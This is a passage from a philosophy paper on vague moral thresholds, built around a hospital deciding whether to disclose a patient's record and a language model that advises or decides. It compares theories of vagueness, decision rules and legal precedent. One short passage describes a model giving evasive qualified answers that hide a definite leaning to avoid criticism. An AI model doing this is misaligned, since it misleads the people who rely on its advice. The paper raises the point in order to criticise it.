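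The paper instead defends the moderate discontinuity view. On this view, beings just above and just below the threshold differ only moderately in status, and any large difference between beings on opposite sides must come mainly from their distance from the threshold, not from the threshold itself. The child's interests might then count twice as much as the dolphin's, but not vastly more. The paper accepts the controversial consequence that we cannot hold both that all persons are equal and that every person's status is far higher than any animal's.

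The argument's premise is that we can't justify where a line falls, and its conclusion is that crossing it makes little moral difference. A critic could accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because if crossing the line makes a great moral difference, our failure to explain its position doesn't make that difference smaller. The argument is more persuasive if no justification exists at all, as Ellis believes about thresholds for murder.

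Applying the idea to acts takes a further step because "permissible" doesn't come in degrees, but an act can still be more or less seriously wrong. Ellis notes that murder is much more serious than theft, even though the law doesn't make it "more prohibited." Similarly, disclosing the record to spare 19 people could be wrong, but less seriously wrong than disclosing it to spare 5.

Hawthorne approaches continuity from epistemicism, and thinks that reflecting on sorites arguments can inform ethics. Anyone who believes in an exact cut-off has a special reason to care about continuity. But the exactness of a line doesn't determine how much changes when we cross it. For example, midnight separates two days exactly, but hardly anything changes then. It may be vague when a man died, even though life and death are very different. So an epistemicist can accept the moderate discontinuity view, and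 an indeterminist can reject it.

Some deontologists do think the change is sudden. Robert Nozick allowed that preventing a catastrophe might justify violating rights, and wrote that he did not imagine the transition as smooth. He compared it to the abrupt changes studied in catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics.

### Errors at 19 and at 5

Suppose that the true cut-off is 20 people and that the hospital always follows the language model's verdict. Let one unit be the moral importance of sparing one person the illness. Since sparing 20 people is just enough to justify disclosure, the patient's claim to confidentiality is worth 20 units.

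On a gradual view, the benefit to others counts against this claim even below the cut-off, so disclosing the record to spare n people does a wrong of 20 − n units. On a fixed view, the benefit doesn't reduce the wrong until it is large enough to justify disclosure, so disclosing the record for fewer than 20 people does the full wrong of 20 units. A compromise, similar to the moderate discontinuity view, adds a small fixed amount, say 2 units, to the gradual figure.

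| Mistaken verdict | Gradual view | Small jump | Fixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Permissible" for 19 people | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| "Permissible" for 5 people | 15 | 17 | 20 |

On the gradual view, the error at 5 is 15 times as bad as the error at 19, but on the fixed view they are equally bad.

The frequency of errors matters too. On the invented response curve used earlier, which is evenly split at 20 people, the model answers "permissible" about 44% of the time for 19 people and 2.3% of the time for 5. If 100 hospitals ask about each number, the expected totals are:

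| People at risk | Mistaken verdicts | Total wrong, gradual view | Total wrong, fixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 876 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 34.5 | 46 |

If flips cluster near the threshold, the gradual view makes that reassuring, because most of the model's mistakes then fall where they do the least harm. For any number of people below 20, the expected wrong from a single answer is at most about 1.1 units. On the fixed view, the clustering is not reassuring, because the mistakes at 19 people do about 19 times as much wrong in total as those at 5.

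How serious a mistake in the other direction is depends on whether disclosure above the cut-off is optional or required. Suppose the model answers "impermissible" for 21 people and the hospital keeps the record closed. If disclosure was optional, the hospital has done nothing wrong, although 21 people fall ill. If disclosure was required, the hospital has wronged them, by 1 unit on the gradual view and by much more if they had a right to protection.

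The same moral question arises if there is no single true cut-off. Suppose that 18, 20 and 22 are all admissible, as in the earlier supervaluationist example, and that the patient's claim is worth as many units as the cut-off. The hospital discloses the record to spare 19 people. On the gradual view, the wrong is 0, 1 or 3 units respectively, so it is small whichever cut-off we use. On the fixed view, it is 0, 20 or 22 units, so nothing settles whether the hospital has wronged the patient gravely or not at all.

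Epistemicists and supervaluationists disagree about whether one of these figures is the true one. Neither theory determines whether to calculate the figures on the gradual view or the fixed one, because that depends on whether a benefit too small to justify a breach of confidence can still make the breach less wrong. So someone who excuses a flip at 19 because the case is close to the line relies on a moral view about confidentiality as well as a theory of vagueness.

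### What the patient can complain of

The fixed view fits the idea that a right protects a person from being traded off against others. Suppose a patient learns that the hospital wrongly opened her record. If it tells her that opening it would have been permissible with just one more person at stake, she may answer that her right was meant to rule out exactly this sort of calculation.

But a threshold deontologist already allows the benefit to be weighed against the wrong above the cut-off. Cook holds that breaking a deontological rule is always wrong in one respect, even when the benefit outweighs that wrong. On this view, a patient loses the same privacy whether the hospital opens their record to spare 21 people or 19, and may be owed the same apology. The cut-off only marks where the benefit begins to outweigh the breach, and at 19 it nearly does. So a deontologist can accept the gradual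 view and still hold that the breach is wrong in itself.

This makes the gradual view seem more plausible in the hospital case, though it won't persuade someone who thinks a justified breach leaves the patient with no complaint. The gradual view also doesn't make every error near a threshold minor, because the size of a single step matters too. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggests that preventing the deaths of fifty innocent people might justify killing one. If fifty is the cut-off, killing someone to save 49 people falls short by one human life, which is a serious shortfall even though it is the smallest possible one.

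## What to do or advise when permissibility is borderline

A hospital with 20 people at risk has to choose whether to disclose the record, however serious a mistake would be. Whether disclosure is permissible, what an adviser may say about it, and what the hospital may do are separate questions. If nothing settles whether disclosure is permissible, an adviser can withhold a verdict, but the hospital can't avoid choosing, because waiting keeps the record closed.

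Suppose the admissible cut-offs are the ten whole numbers from 16 to 25, so every case from 16 to 24 people is borderline. Suppose also that disclosure is never merely optional, so the hospital must keep the record closed below the cut-off and must open it at or above the cut-off. For 20 people, either choice is then right on five of the cut-offs and wrong on the other five.

### Advice when nothing settles the answer

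Williams calls the search for usable advice in such cases the Decision Ought Challenge. In his example, it is borderline whether you promised to vote for Mary. The advice that you ought to vote for her if and only if you promised is correct, but it doesn't help you decide. In the hospital case, "open the record if and only if the cut-off is 20 or lower" is also correct but unhelpful.

Williams's advice depends on what vagueness is. If it is a kind of ignorance, the hospital can treat the case like any other choice under uncertainty. But philosophers disagree about how to make such choices. Suppose one act is worth 1 if it keeps a promise and 0 if it doesn't, while another is certainly worth 0.8. Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely gives the first act an expected value of 0.5, so she should choose the second. Williams, however, thinks only uncertainty about facts should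 enter this calculation, not uncertainty about values. If her doubt is about values, the first act's expected value is either 1 or 0, and she can't tell which. He is inclined to count doubt about vague moral principles as factual, but knows of no compelling argument for this.

Ruth Chang raises another problem for treating hard comparisons of value as ordinary uncertainty. If a donor expected exactly equal value from an arts charity and a homeless charity, an extra penny for one should settle her choice, but it doesn't. Similarly, a hospital that is torn about 20 people will probably still be torn about 21.

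The hospital may also be unsure which moral theory is correct, and suspect that the correct one leaves the case unsettled. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross argue that the dominant views of choice under uncertainty about values can't be applied to an agent in this position. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to permissible preferences.

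Williams also considers several other rules that could apply if vagueness is not ignorance. On a theory with gaps, borderline claims are neither true nor false, so it isn't true that opening the record is impermissible, and it isn't true that keeping it closed is impermissible. The following example counts against inferring that the hospital may do whichever it likes. Suppose you have promised something blue to a bower bird, a bird that collects blue objects, and you can bring it a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon, even though it isn't true that bringing the fork is impermissible.

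Degree theorists handle this example better by choosing the option whose permissibility is true to the highest degree. If the degree is the share of cut-offs that make a choice right, the two choices tie at 0.5 for 20 people. For 22 people, opening the record has the higher degree, 0.7 to 0.3. A known weakness of this rule is that in some cases of ordinary uncertainty, the option most likely to be objectively permissible is the wrong choice because it risks too much.

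Williams's own proposal, which he calls mind making, builds on a form of supervaluationism. A choice is allowed if it is not determinately impermissible, so the hospital may open the record for 20 people or keep it closed. But it can't choose arbitrarily. If it opens the record, it must judge that 20 people are enough and act on that judgement in later cases too. Williams defends this freedom by pointing out that anyone who condemns the hospital must also take a side on the unsettled question.

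He doesn't think the hospital should feel comfortable about its decision, because the same process could just as easily have produced the opposite one. He compares an agent who decides this way to an unreliable coffee machine that occasionally makes great coffee. A good agent therefore avoids these judgement calls where she can, for example by bringing the spoon.

The strongest objection comes from Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*. Alice is about to enter a cabinet, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, After-Alice, will be Alice. Alice can arrange for After-Alice to receive $20,000 or $1, or for her brother Bob to receive $100,000 while After-Alice watches. Alice hates Bob, but if she had to watch him get the money, family duty would make her value it as much as her own. She doesn't care about After-Alice's money if After-Alice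 is someone else.

If After-Alice is Alice, the gift to Bob is best and the $1 is worst. If After-Alice is someone else, the $20,000 and the $1 are equally good, and the gift to Bob is worst. Williams's rule allows the $1 because it is among the best options on one way of settling whether After-Alice is Alice. But choosing it would be absurd, since the $20,000 is never worse and may be much better. Bales concludes that an option is never worth choosing if some alternative is at least as good on every way of settling the matter and better on at least one.

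Williams could add this requirement to his rule and keep the rest of his account. It makes no difference to the hospital's choice about 20 people, because each option is better than the other on some cut-offs.

### A month later, 22 people

Now suppose that a month later another 22 people are at risk, in a case that is otherwise the same but concerns a different patient's record. Considered alone, this case is borderline too, and the hospital may again make either choice. Across the two cases it can act in four ways:

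| For 20 people | For 22 people | Cut-offs on which both choices are right |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the record | Opens the record | 16 to 20 |
| Keeps it closed | Opens the record | 21 and 22 |
| Keeps it closed | Keeps it closed | 23 to 25 |
| Opens the record | Keeps it closed | None |

In the last row, the hospital has made two choices that are each allowed alone, but no admissible cut-off supports both together. The same penumbral connection makes a reversal wrong when both verdicts concern borderline cases.

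The pair also leads to a worse outcome than necessary. A hospital that opens only the first record breaches one patient's confidence and spares 20 people. Opening only the second would have spared 22, also with one breach. Williams warns that someone who resolves an indeterminate question one way and later the other can become a "value pump", ending up determinately worse off than she needed to be. This is why he says that making up one's mind binds future choices.

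If the hospital opens the record for 20 people, it must also open it for 22, but keeping it closed for 20 doesn't settle what to do for 22, since the cut-off might be 21 or 25.

A critic could reply that the hospital didn't know a second case was coming. By the time it hears about the 22 people, it has already opened the first record and can no longer choose the better trade-off. Opening the second record as well will be right only if the cut-off is 22 or lower. This seems a good reply for a hospital that now regrets its first decision and believes 20 people were too few. It is less convincing if the hospital still defends that decision, because it then can't explain why 22 people are not enough.

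The problem also depends on assuming that disclosure is never merely optional. If disclosure were optional from 18 people to 30, the hospital could open the record for 20 and keep it closed for 22 without acting impermissibly either time. Acting in this pattern may therefore be acceptable, even though an adviser who said "permissible for 20" and "impermissible for 22" would still have contradicted herself.

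### Questions an agent cannot put down

In *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*, Sud doubts that philosophers can offer the guidance Williams is looking for. He starts from a difference between "bald" and "ought". Once you have decided that a man is borderline bald, it is odd to go on wondering whether he is bald. But suppose Regina is on her way to a party she promised to attend when a stranger asks for help that would make her miss it. If the stranger's need is neither trifling nor serious, she may know all the relevant facts, realise that her case is in the middle of a sorites series, and still reasonably wonder what to do.

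One of his explanations is that an agent cannot escape such questions:

1. A rational agent decides not to act in a situation only if she decides that she may behave on a whim there.
2. If she refuses to consider what she ought to do, she is deciding not to act and to behave on a whim instead.
3. So she refuses to consider the question only if she decides that she may behave on a whim.
4. In a borderline case she does not decide this, because if she ought to help the stranger, she may not behave on a whim.
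5. So she cannot refuse to consider the question.

His other explanation is that no precise question can replace the vague one. Someone who can't tell whether a man is bald can ask how many hairs he has, and the answer gives her everything she wanted to know. But the hospital already knows that 20 people are at risk, and if an adviser adds that disclosure is right on five of the ten admissible cut-offs, the hospital still has to decide what to do.

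Sud therefore recommends a kind of quietism. Regina will remain perplexed, but her perplexity isn't a sign of a hidden answer, so philosophers should accept it and stop devising ever more elaborate decision rules.

The second premise of Sud's argument is open to doubt. A nurse who follows the hospital's protocol may never consider what she ought to do about this record, yet she isn't acting on a whim. Sud could answer that somebody had to decide what the protocol should be and whether to follow it. This moves the question to another person or an earlier time but doesn't remove it.

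A more serious objection is that there can be guidance about several cases together even when there is none about a single case. Perhaps the hospital has no guidance on what to do about 20 people. It can still learn that opening the record for 20 and keeping it closed for 22 is a bad combination, and it doesn't need a hidden fact about the cut-off to see this.

Wen asks what we should do when permissibility is vague and lists four possible answers: perform the act, refrain, do whatever we prefer, or do nothing at all. He doesn't choose among them, and argues that we first need to understand what moral vagueness is. On his theory, someone who calls a borderline act permissible is expressing a point of view that rests on one precisification, and adopting that precisification doesn't make the case any less borderline. An adviser who accepted this might say "if 18 people are enough, you may disclose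 the record", and leave open whether 18 are enough.

However, Wen's theory is compatible with all four of his answers. The hospital could accept that its verdict is only a point of view and then open the record, keep it closed or toss a coin. Still, he seems right that theory comes first to some extent, since the advice in Williams's survey differs between gaps and degrees.

### Five policies

The hospital, or a language model that advises it, could follow any of five policies in borderline cases. The fifth row uses a hypothetical cut-off of 19.

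| Policy | 20 people | 22 people | Risk of opening only the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that the case is borderline | Same report | Same report | Depends on what the hospital then does |
| Refrain | Closed | Closed | None |
| Pick either option | Either | Either | Possible |
| Randomise each time | Coin toss | Coin toss | 25% |
| Pick a cut-off and keep to it | Opened | Opened | None |

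**Reporting** suits anyone who thinks we should assert only what we know, or only what is determinately true. It is a policy about what to say, so it can be combined with any of the other policies. If a hospital receives the report and does nothing, it has in effect refrained.

**Refraining** is much easier to defend if the only doubt is whether disclosure is forbidden or optional, because keeping the record closed is then permissible on every cut-off, like bringing the bower bird the spoon. If disclosure is instead required whenever it is permissible, keeping the record closed may also be wrong. Williams mentions a principle of moral safety, on which it is wrong even to risk doing wrong, and one could extend it from risk to indeterminacy, but in this case it would count against both choices. A hospital that always refrains in borderline cases also has a cut-off in practice, at 25 people.

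**Picking either option** fits both the rule for theories with gaps and the permissive theories of vague language. But a speaker who later withdraws a verdict can't undo an action already based on it, such as a hospital's disclosure.

**Randomising** is hard to recommend on any of these theories, although an epistemicist who especially fears being wrong every time might choose it. Sud reports Chang's example of Jack, who must sort people into bald and not bald and can happily toss a coin over a borderline case. Few people would feel comfortable settling a moral question that way. Coin tosses are also independent, so a hospital that used them would open the first record and not the second in a quarter of such sequences. A language model whose answers followed the invented response curve used earlier would do so about 19% of the time. The hospital could avoid this by drawing one of the ten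 cut-offs at random and keeping it.

Mind making requires **keeping to a cut-off**, at least as far as past decisions have settled the matter. Degree theorists and epistemicists can say more about where the cut-off should be. On the degrees given above, the hospital should open the record at 21 or more people, and may either open it or keep it closed at 20. If wrongly disclosing and wrongly withholding are equally bad, an epistemicist would put the cut-off where her confidence that disclosure is permissible passes one half.

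When the hospital must choose between full disclosure and none, the best of these policies seems to be to keep to a cut-off and report that the case is borderline. The cut-off protects the hospital from the bad pair, and the report keeps people from thinking the cut-off was discovered rather than chosen.

There is often a third option. Suppose for simplicity that only 16 and 24 are admissible cut-offs, that each person spared counts for one unit, and that the patient's claim counts for as many units as the cut-off. The hospital could release part of the record, which would halve the intrusion and spare 11 of the 20 people.

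| Option | Value if the cut-off is 16 | Value if the cut-off is 24 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the full record | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Release part of it | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Keep it closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing part of the record is not the best option on either cut-off. If the hospital must always take the best option, a partial release is determinately impermissible, and one of the rules Bales considers would exclude it. Another of his rules adds up each option's value across all the ways of settling the vagueness and favours the partial release. He leaves the choice between the rules to his readers. A partial release seems sensible here, because it falls only 1 unit short of the best option on either cut-off, while each alternative could fall 4 short.

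### A model that advises and a model that acts

Unlike the hospital, a language model that only gives advice can describe the case without deciding it. It can also look for an option such as a partial release, or suggest asking the patient for consent, before anyone has to make a judgement call.

An AI system that handles requests for records without anyone approving each decision must either release the record or keep it closed, and replying that the case is borderline keeps it closed. The system can pass the decision to a doctor if one is available in time. Otherwise it needs a policy for acting, and mind making is difficult for a system that starts each conversation with no memory of the last. It may judge in one conversation that 20 people are enough, but it won't remember that judgement when it gets the request about 22. Somebody has to store the commitment outside the conversation,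 either as a cut-off in the system's standing instructions or as a log of past decisions that it must consult.

Setting the temperature to zero isn't a substitute, because a differently worded request about 22 people could still get the opposite decision.

### Forced verdicts and qualified answers

A user can create a flip by allowing only "yes" or "no". Sud notes that someone on a forced march has no option to shrug or to say "don't ask me that". Suppose that a language model forms an overall impression of the reasons on each run, from −10 (strongly against disclosure) to 10 (strongly for it). The impression averages (n − 20)/2 for n people and varies evenly by up to 2 points either way. If the model must give a verdict, it answers "permissible" for anything above zero. If it may also answer "close", it does so for anything between −3 and 3. These invented figures give the following rates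 of disagreement between two runs:

| People at risk | Range of impressions | Only "permissible" or "impermissible" | "Close" also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 to 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 22 | −1 to 3 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 24 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 30 | 3 to 7 | 0% | 0% |

The model's assessments vary equally in both columns. Allowing the answer "close" moves the disagreement to the edge of the "close" range, where the two answers conflict less.

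A qualified answer can also give the same reasons from run to run. For 20 people, the model can answer that disclosure would spare them a serious illness, that it would breach a patient's confidence without consent and might weaken trust in the hospital, and that neither side clearly outweighs the other. That answer is the same whether the model's impression falls slightly above or below zero. However, stability alone is a poor test, because a model that called every case close would never flip.

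A model that gives the same qualified answer for any number of people is being evasive about 1 person and about 1,000, where the answer is clear. A user can check for this by changing the number and seeing whether the answer changes. A qualified answer is also evasive if the model hides a definite leaning to avoid criticism, or lists considerations that would apply equally to any number of people.

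Evasion is harder to spot when the case really is close. "It's a borderline case, for these reasons" may be a complete answer to a student who asks whether disclosure to spare 20 people is permissible, but it doesn't answer a hospital that asks what to do tonight, just as it wouldn't answer Regina. The model can add that a partial release may be better than either extreme, and that if the hospital must choose between full disclosure and none, each choice is defensible. The model should also ask what the hospital did last time. If the hospital opened a record last month to spare 20 people and still stands by that decision, it has no good reason to refuse to open one tonight to spare 22.

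## Treating like cases alike and fixing a line by rule

A hospital can compare a new decision with its earlier ones, but the people affected by a language model's verdicts usually know nothing about each other. Suppose two hospitals ask the same model whether they may disclose a patient's record to spare 20 people, and their cases match in every relevant way. The model answers "permissible" to the first, which discloses Ann's record, and "impermissible" to the second, which keeps Ben's private. Each verdict may be acceptable on its own, but if Ann asks why strangers have read her medical history and not Ben's, nobody can name a difference between the cases that explains it.

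### Unfairness and error

Ann is complaining about unequal treatment, which is different from a mistake. If the true cut-off is 30 people and both hospitals disclose on the model's advice, both patients suffer the same wrong. If competent judges may go either way at 20 people, neither hospital has made a mistake, but Ann still fares worse than Ben for no reason to do with her. The 20 people near Ben's hospital have the opposite complaint, since they fall ill and the 20 near Ann's do not.

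One could reply that Ann has nothing to complain about. If the hospital was free to open her record, it did not wrong her, and Ben was lucky. The reply seems right if two doctors decided independently, because neither is responsible for how the other treats patients. It is less convincing when one system answers both hospitals, because its developer could have made the answers match.

Drawing lots can be a fair way to decide which of two patients gets a kidney they need equally badly, because each has the same chance. But the lottery is needed only because there is one kidney, whereas a model can give two people the same verdict. A model's random draw also may not give Ann and Ben equal chances. Haonan Huang found that some models lean towards the word "no", so a patient's privacy could depend on whether a doctor typed "approve" or "oppose".

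### The quietest rave

Judges faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) takes its main example from a 1994 British statute on raves. The police may order an organiser to shut down amplified night-time music that is likely to cause "serious distress to the inhabitants of the locality", and refusing is a crime. Endicott imagines a million organisers on trial for refusing, whose concerts were identical except that each was imperceptibly quieter than the one before. They range from an organiser who tormented the whole county of Shropshire to one who played "Greensleeves" on a Walkman.

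The court must convict or acquit each organiser, and it would be absurd to convict them all or acquit them all. So it has to convict one organiser and acquit the next, even though nobody could hear the difference between their concerts. Endicott concludes that courts cannot always apply the law or decide like cases alike, although lawyers expect them to do both. The law doesn't identify the quietest concert that counts as a rave, so in some cases it gives the judge no answer to apply. Wherever she draws the line, she treats two materially identical concerts differently.

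Some legal theorists think that the law has other ways to settle such cases. Ronald Dworkin imagines Hercules, a judge with superhuman ability who reads each statute in light of the principles that best justify the whole legal system. Endicott thinks that even Hercules would find no quietest rave, because principles such as the protection of liberty are vague too.

A rule that the plaintiff loses unclear cases doesn't help either. Suppose some goods are a borderline case of "satisfactory quality". If the buyer has already paid, she sues for her money back and loses. If she hasn't paid, the seller sues for the price and loses. The result depends on whether the buyer has already paid, which has nothing to do with the quality of the goods. It can also be unclear whether a case is unclear, so the rule would need its own line between clear and unclear cases.

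Endicott's argument depends on neighbouring cases. If two organisers play at exactly the same volume, a court that knows about both can always give them the same verdict. His argument therefore doesn't excuse treating Ann and Ben differently, because their cases match exactly, but it does show that equal treatment has a limit. Even if every hospital discloses when 20 people are at risk and none does when 19 are, Ann can compare herself with a patient whose hospital had one fewer person at risk. No rule can remove that complaint, because demanding the same treatment for all cases that differ only trivially is a form of tolerance, which leads back to the sorites paradox.

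Endicott accepts that where the law gives no answer, a judge could not get a better outcome than a coin toss would give. He still thinks she should not toss a coin, because a judge who sees a single rave case may never be sure that it has no answer, and because the discipline of looking for reasons protects her against prejudice and corruption. A language model needs some of this discipline too. If it drew lots whenever a case looked close, it could miss a fact that made the case clear.

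### How much depends on the theory of vagueness

Endicott's claim that some legal questions have no right answer requires him to reject epistemicism, as he acknowledges. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, replies that theories of vagueness settle much less about law than people think. An epistemicist, who believes that "rave" has an exact boundary, can add a legal principle that allows judges in borderline cases to proceed as if the boundary were on either side of the case. The law would then permit either verdict. Conversely, a contextualist can say that ordinary conversation fixes no exact boundary for "rave", but that legal practice requires judges to presuppose one.

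Silk also argues that if vagueness threatens the rule of law, it does so whichever theory of vagueness is correct. People who see a court convict one organiser and acquit the next will worry about arbitrary decisions whether the line is hidden or doesn't exist. An epistemicist judge is no better off than Endicott's, because she knows that there is a quietest rave that warrants conviction but cannot find it.

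The same is true of Ann and Ben. An epistemicist can tell Ann that one of the two verdicts was false, but this doesn't explain why she and Ben got different ones. The theories still differ about error, because an epistemicist who doesn't add Silk's extra principle has to say that a court which draws the line too low convicts innocent people.

### Precedents and numbers

A court can stop giving identical cases different verdicts by fixing a cut-off. Precedent, which binds later judges to earlier decisions, fixes the cut-off gradually. Suppose, as before, that the admissible cut-offs run from 16 to 25 people. A court that permits disclosure for 20 rules out every cut-off above 20. If it later forbids disclosure for 17, only 18, 19 and 20 remain. Precedent thus extends Williams's mind making from one agent to everyone under the court's authority.

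The drawback is that the order of the cases matters. If the first case had involved 17 people and the court had permitted disclosure, the cut-off could only have been 16 or 17, and many later patients would have had less protection.

A legislature can fix the whole line at once by choosing a number. Courts sometimes do this too, such as by specifying a period that counts as "within a reasonable time". A number lets people know in advance which side of the line they are on, but it rarely removes all vagueness. Endicott cites an Ontario regulation that forbids taking a bullfrog unless its tibia is at least five centimetres long, and asks about a curved tibia that measures four centimetres beside a ruler and six with a tape. Similarly, a rule that permits disclosure to spare 20 people a serious illness leaves open how serious the illness must be.

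Exact limits also give the wrong result in some cases that a flexible standard would get right. Endicott points out that a decibel limit for raves would cover concerts that the police have no good reason to stop, or miss some that they should stop, or both. He calls a decision arbitrary in the objectionable sense when it departs from the reasons behind the law, and an exact limit can produce such decisions more often than a vague standard. Likewise, if a time limit for bringing criminal cases to trial suits shoplifting, it would be too short for stock-market fraud.

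The hospital faces the same trade-off. Suppose the true cut-off is 10 people at risk for a vaccination date and 30 for a psychiatric history. Suppose also that requests are split evenly between the two types of record, and that the numbers at risk are spread evenly from 1 to 40. A rule with a single line at 20 gives the wrong answer about vaccination dates for 10 to 19 people and about psychiatric histories for 20 to 29. A flexible judge knows both cut-offs only roughly, so she answers at random within four people of the right one and correctly everywhere else.

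| Method | Mistaken verdicts | Opposite verdicts when a case is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| One line at 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Flexible judgement | 11% | 11% |
| Separate lines at 10 and 30 | 0% | 0% |

Separate lines look ideal only because they are in exactly the right places. If each is off by five people, the rate of mistakes rises to 12.5%, slightly worse than flexible judgement. Real records also differ in many more ways than these two. Endicott doubts that anyone could replace words such as "riot" or "torture" with a useful list of exact rules, because the police could not follow a list that detailed. This objection is weaker for a language model, which can consult a much longer list, but somebody still has to foresee the cases and write the list.

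A vague rule can instead leave the decision to people who will know more. Silk discusses the philosopher Scott Soames's example of an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park. A later judge could decide that a skateboard is not a vehicle if the ordinance's purpose was to reduce pollution, but that it is one if the purpose was to prevent accidents on crowded paths. Soames thinks epistemicists cannot explain this advantage of vagueness. Silk replies that they can, because the lawmakers' purpose may be one of the facts that determine what "vehicle" applies to.

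### One model answering many people

Human judges need published decisions and courts of appeal to keep their verdicts consistent. A hospital that uses a language model can write "20 or more" into its standing instructions and have ordinary software compare the number at risk with 20, which prevents flips at the line.

But a misplaced line does more harm when it is applied to every case. If the right cut-off for Ann's type of record is 30, human judges who disagree will protect some of the patients in cases from 20 to 29, while a model with a fixed line at 20 will protect none of them. Disagreement also shows the public that a question is hard and gives a losing party an opposing decision to cite.

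Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe a related danger they call ambiguity collapse, in which a model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the usual ways people argue about its meaning. They use "ambiguity" broadly enough to include vagueness. In one example, state law prohibited school library books that depict "sex acts", and an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for them. They consider the Bible a classic borderline case, but a bare "yes" or "no" from the model hides this.

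People and institutions also settle the meaning of vague words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models differ because they apply the same tendencies at enormous scale, users often treat their answers as final, and nobody can appeal to a higher authority as they could after a court's decision. An early interpretation can also become the default when people reuse the model's answers. Courts can limit this effect. Some judges decide only the dispute in front of them and avoid general pronouncements, and a court can decline to hear a case that has come too early.

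The worry conflicts with attempts to make models more consistent. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrow two methods from American law. One keeps rewriting a rule until it is less ambiguous, as a government agency might. The other tells the model how to interpret rules, as judges follow established principles for reading statutes. They report that both show initial promise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this approach treats reasonable moral disagreement as noise. He and colleagues had several models apply rules written by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the models disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that complete agreement might have been more troubling, because it would have suggested a consensus that doesn't exist.

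They are right that agreement between models doesn't show that a question is closed, but flipping verdicts doesn't keep it open. Ann's hospital sees only "permissible" and Ben's sees only "impermissible", so neither learns that the case is borderline. If the model keeps to one cut-off and reports that the case is borderline, it treats both hospitals alike and leaves the choice of cut-off open to criticism.

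### Measuring what a rule leaves open

Someone who rewrites a rule needs a way to tell whether the new version leaves less open. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose measuring this by disagreement about cases. For each case, they ask a group of raters whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it, and combine the answers into an average x between 0 and 1. The disagreement about that case is

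d = 4x(1 − x),

which is 0 if everyone gives the same clear verdict and 1 if the verdicts are evenly split. It also equals 1 if every rater is completely undecided. The rule's score is the average of d over all the cases.

Suppose half the raters think the rule "disclose the record if enough people are at risk" permits disclosure when 20 people are at risk, 60% think so for 22, nobody thinks so for 1 and everybody does for 1,000. The four values of d are 1, 0.96, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.49. If the test included only the cases with 20 and 22 people, the score would be 0.98. Dong and colleagues therefore warn that scores are comparable only between rules tested on the same cases with the same raters. A low score also doesn't make a rule good, since "disclose the record if at least two people are at risk" would score close to zero.

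Dong and colleagues also tried replacing human raters with language models that played people with different views. On 20 university speech policies, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with human raters' scores. That is moderate and comes from a single subject area, so simulated raters can help with a draft but are a poor substitute for asking people.

They used the simulated raters to test the common defence that vague wording helps opponents agree. In four sets of proposals from online public discussions, more ambiguous proposals did not attract more support across opposing groups. The data are only correlational, but they suggest that a hospital shouldn't keep its threshold vague just to win wider support. Soames's reason for leaving it vague, that later decision makers may know more, seems better.

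### What developers publish

Developers also have to choose between rules and judgement when they write public documents about how their models should behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), clear rules are more transparent and predictable, "make violations easier to identify", and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But when Anthropic announced the document, it said it wants models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", so that they can exercise judgement in new situations. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes an analysis in which Shany and his co-authors read the document as mostly broad standards and argue that this choice has implications far beyond drafting style.

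OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which it calls a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Liao and colleagues found, with a simplified version of OpenAI's rules, that a long list of rules doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. Dong and colleagues mention a similar result for written principles in general, with different systems agreeing only 73% of the time when applying the same principles.

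A hospital or a health regulator would be better placed to set the hospital's number than either company, which knows little about the hospital's patients and doesn't have to answer to them as a hospital or regulator does. Each company's document also has to serve people in many countries who ask about everything from medical records to library books. A fixed number makes sense for frequent, similar requests, such as those for vaccination dates, especially if a doctor can make exceptions and must give reasons for them. Requests for psychiatric histories are probably too rare and varied for a single number to work well.

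Since Ann and Ben are at different hospitals, only a shared authority such as the regulator could set one line for both. If it chose 20, both hospitals would open the record. Ann could then find out who chose the number and argue for a higher one.
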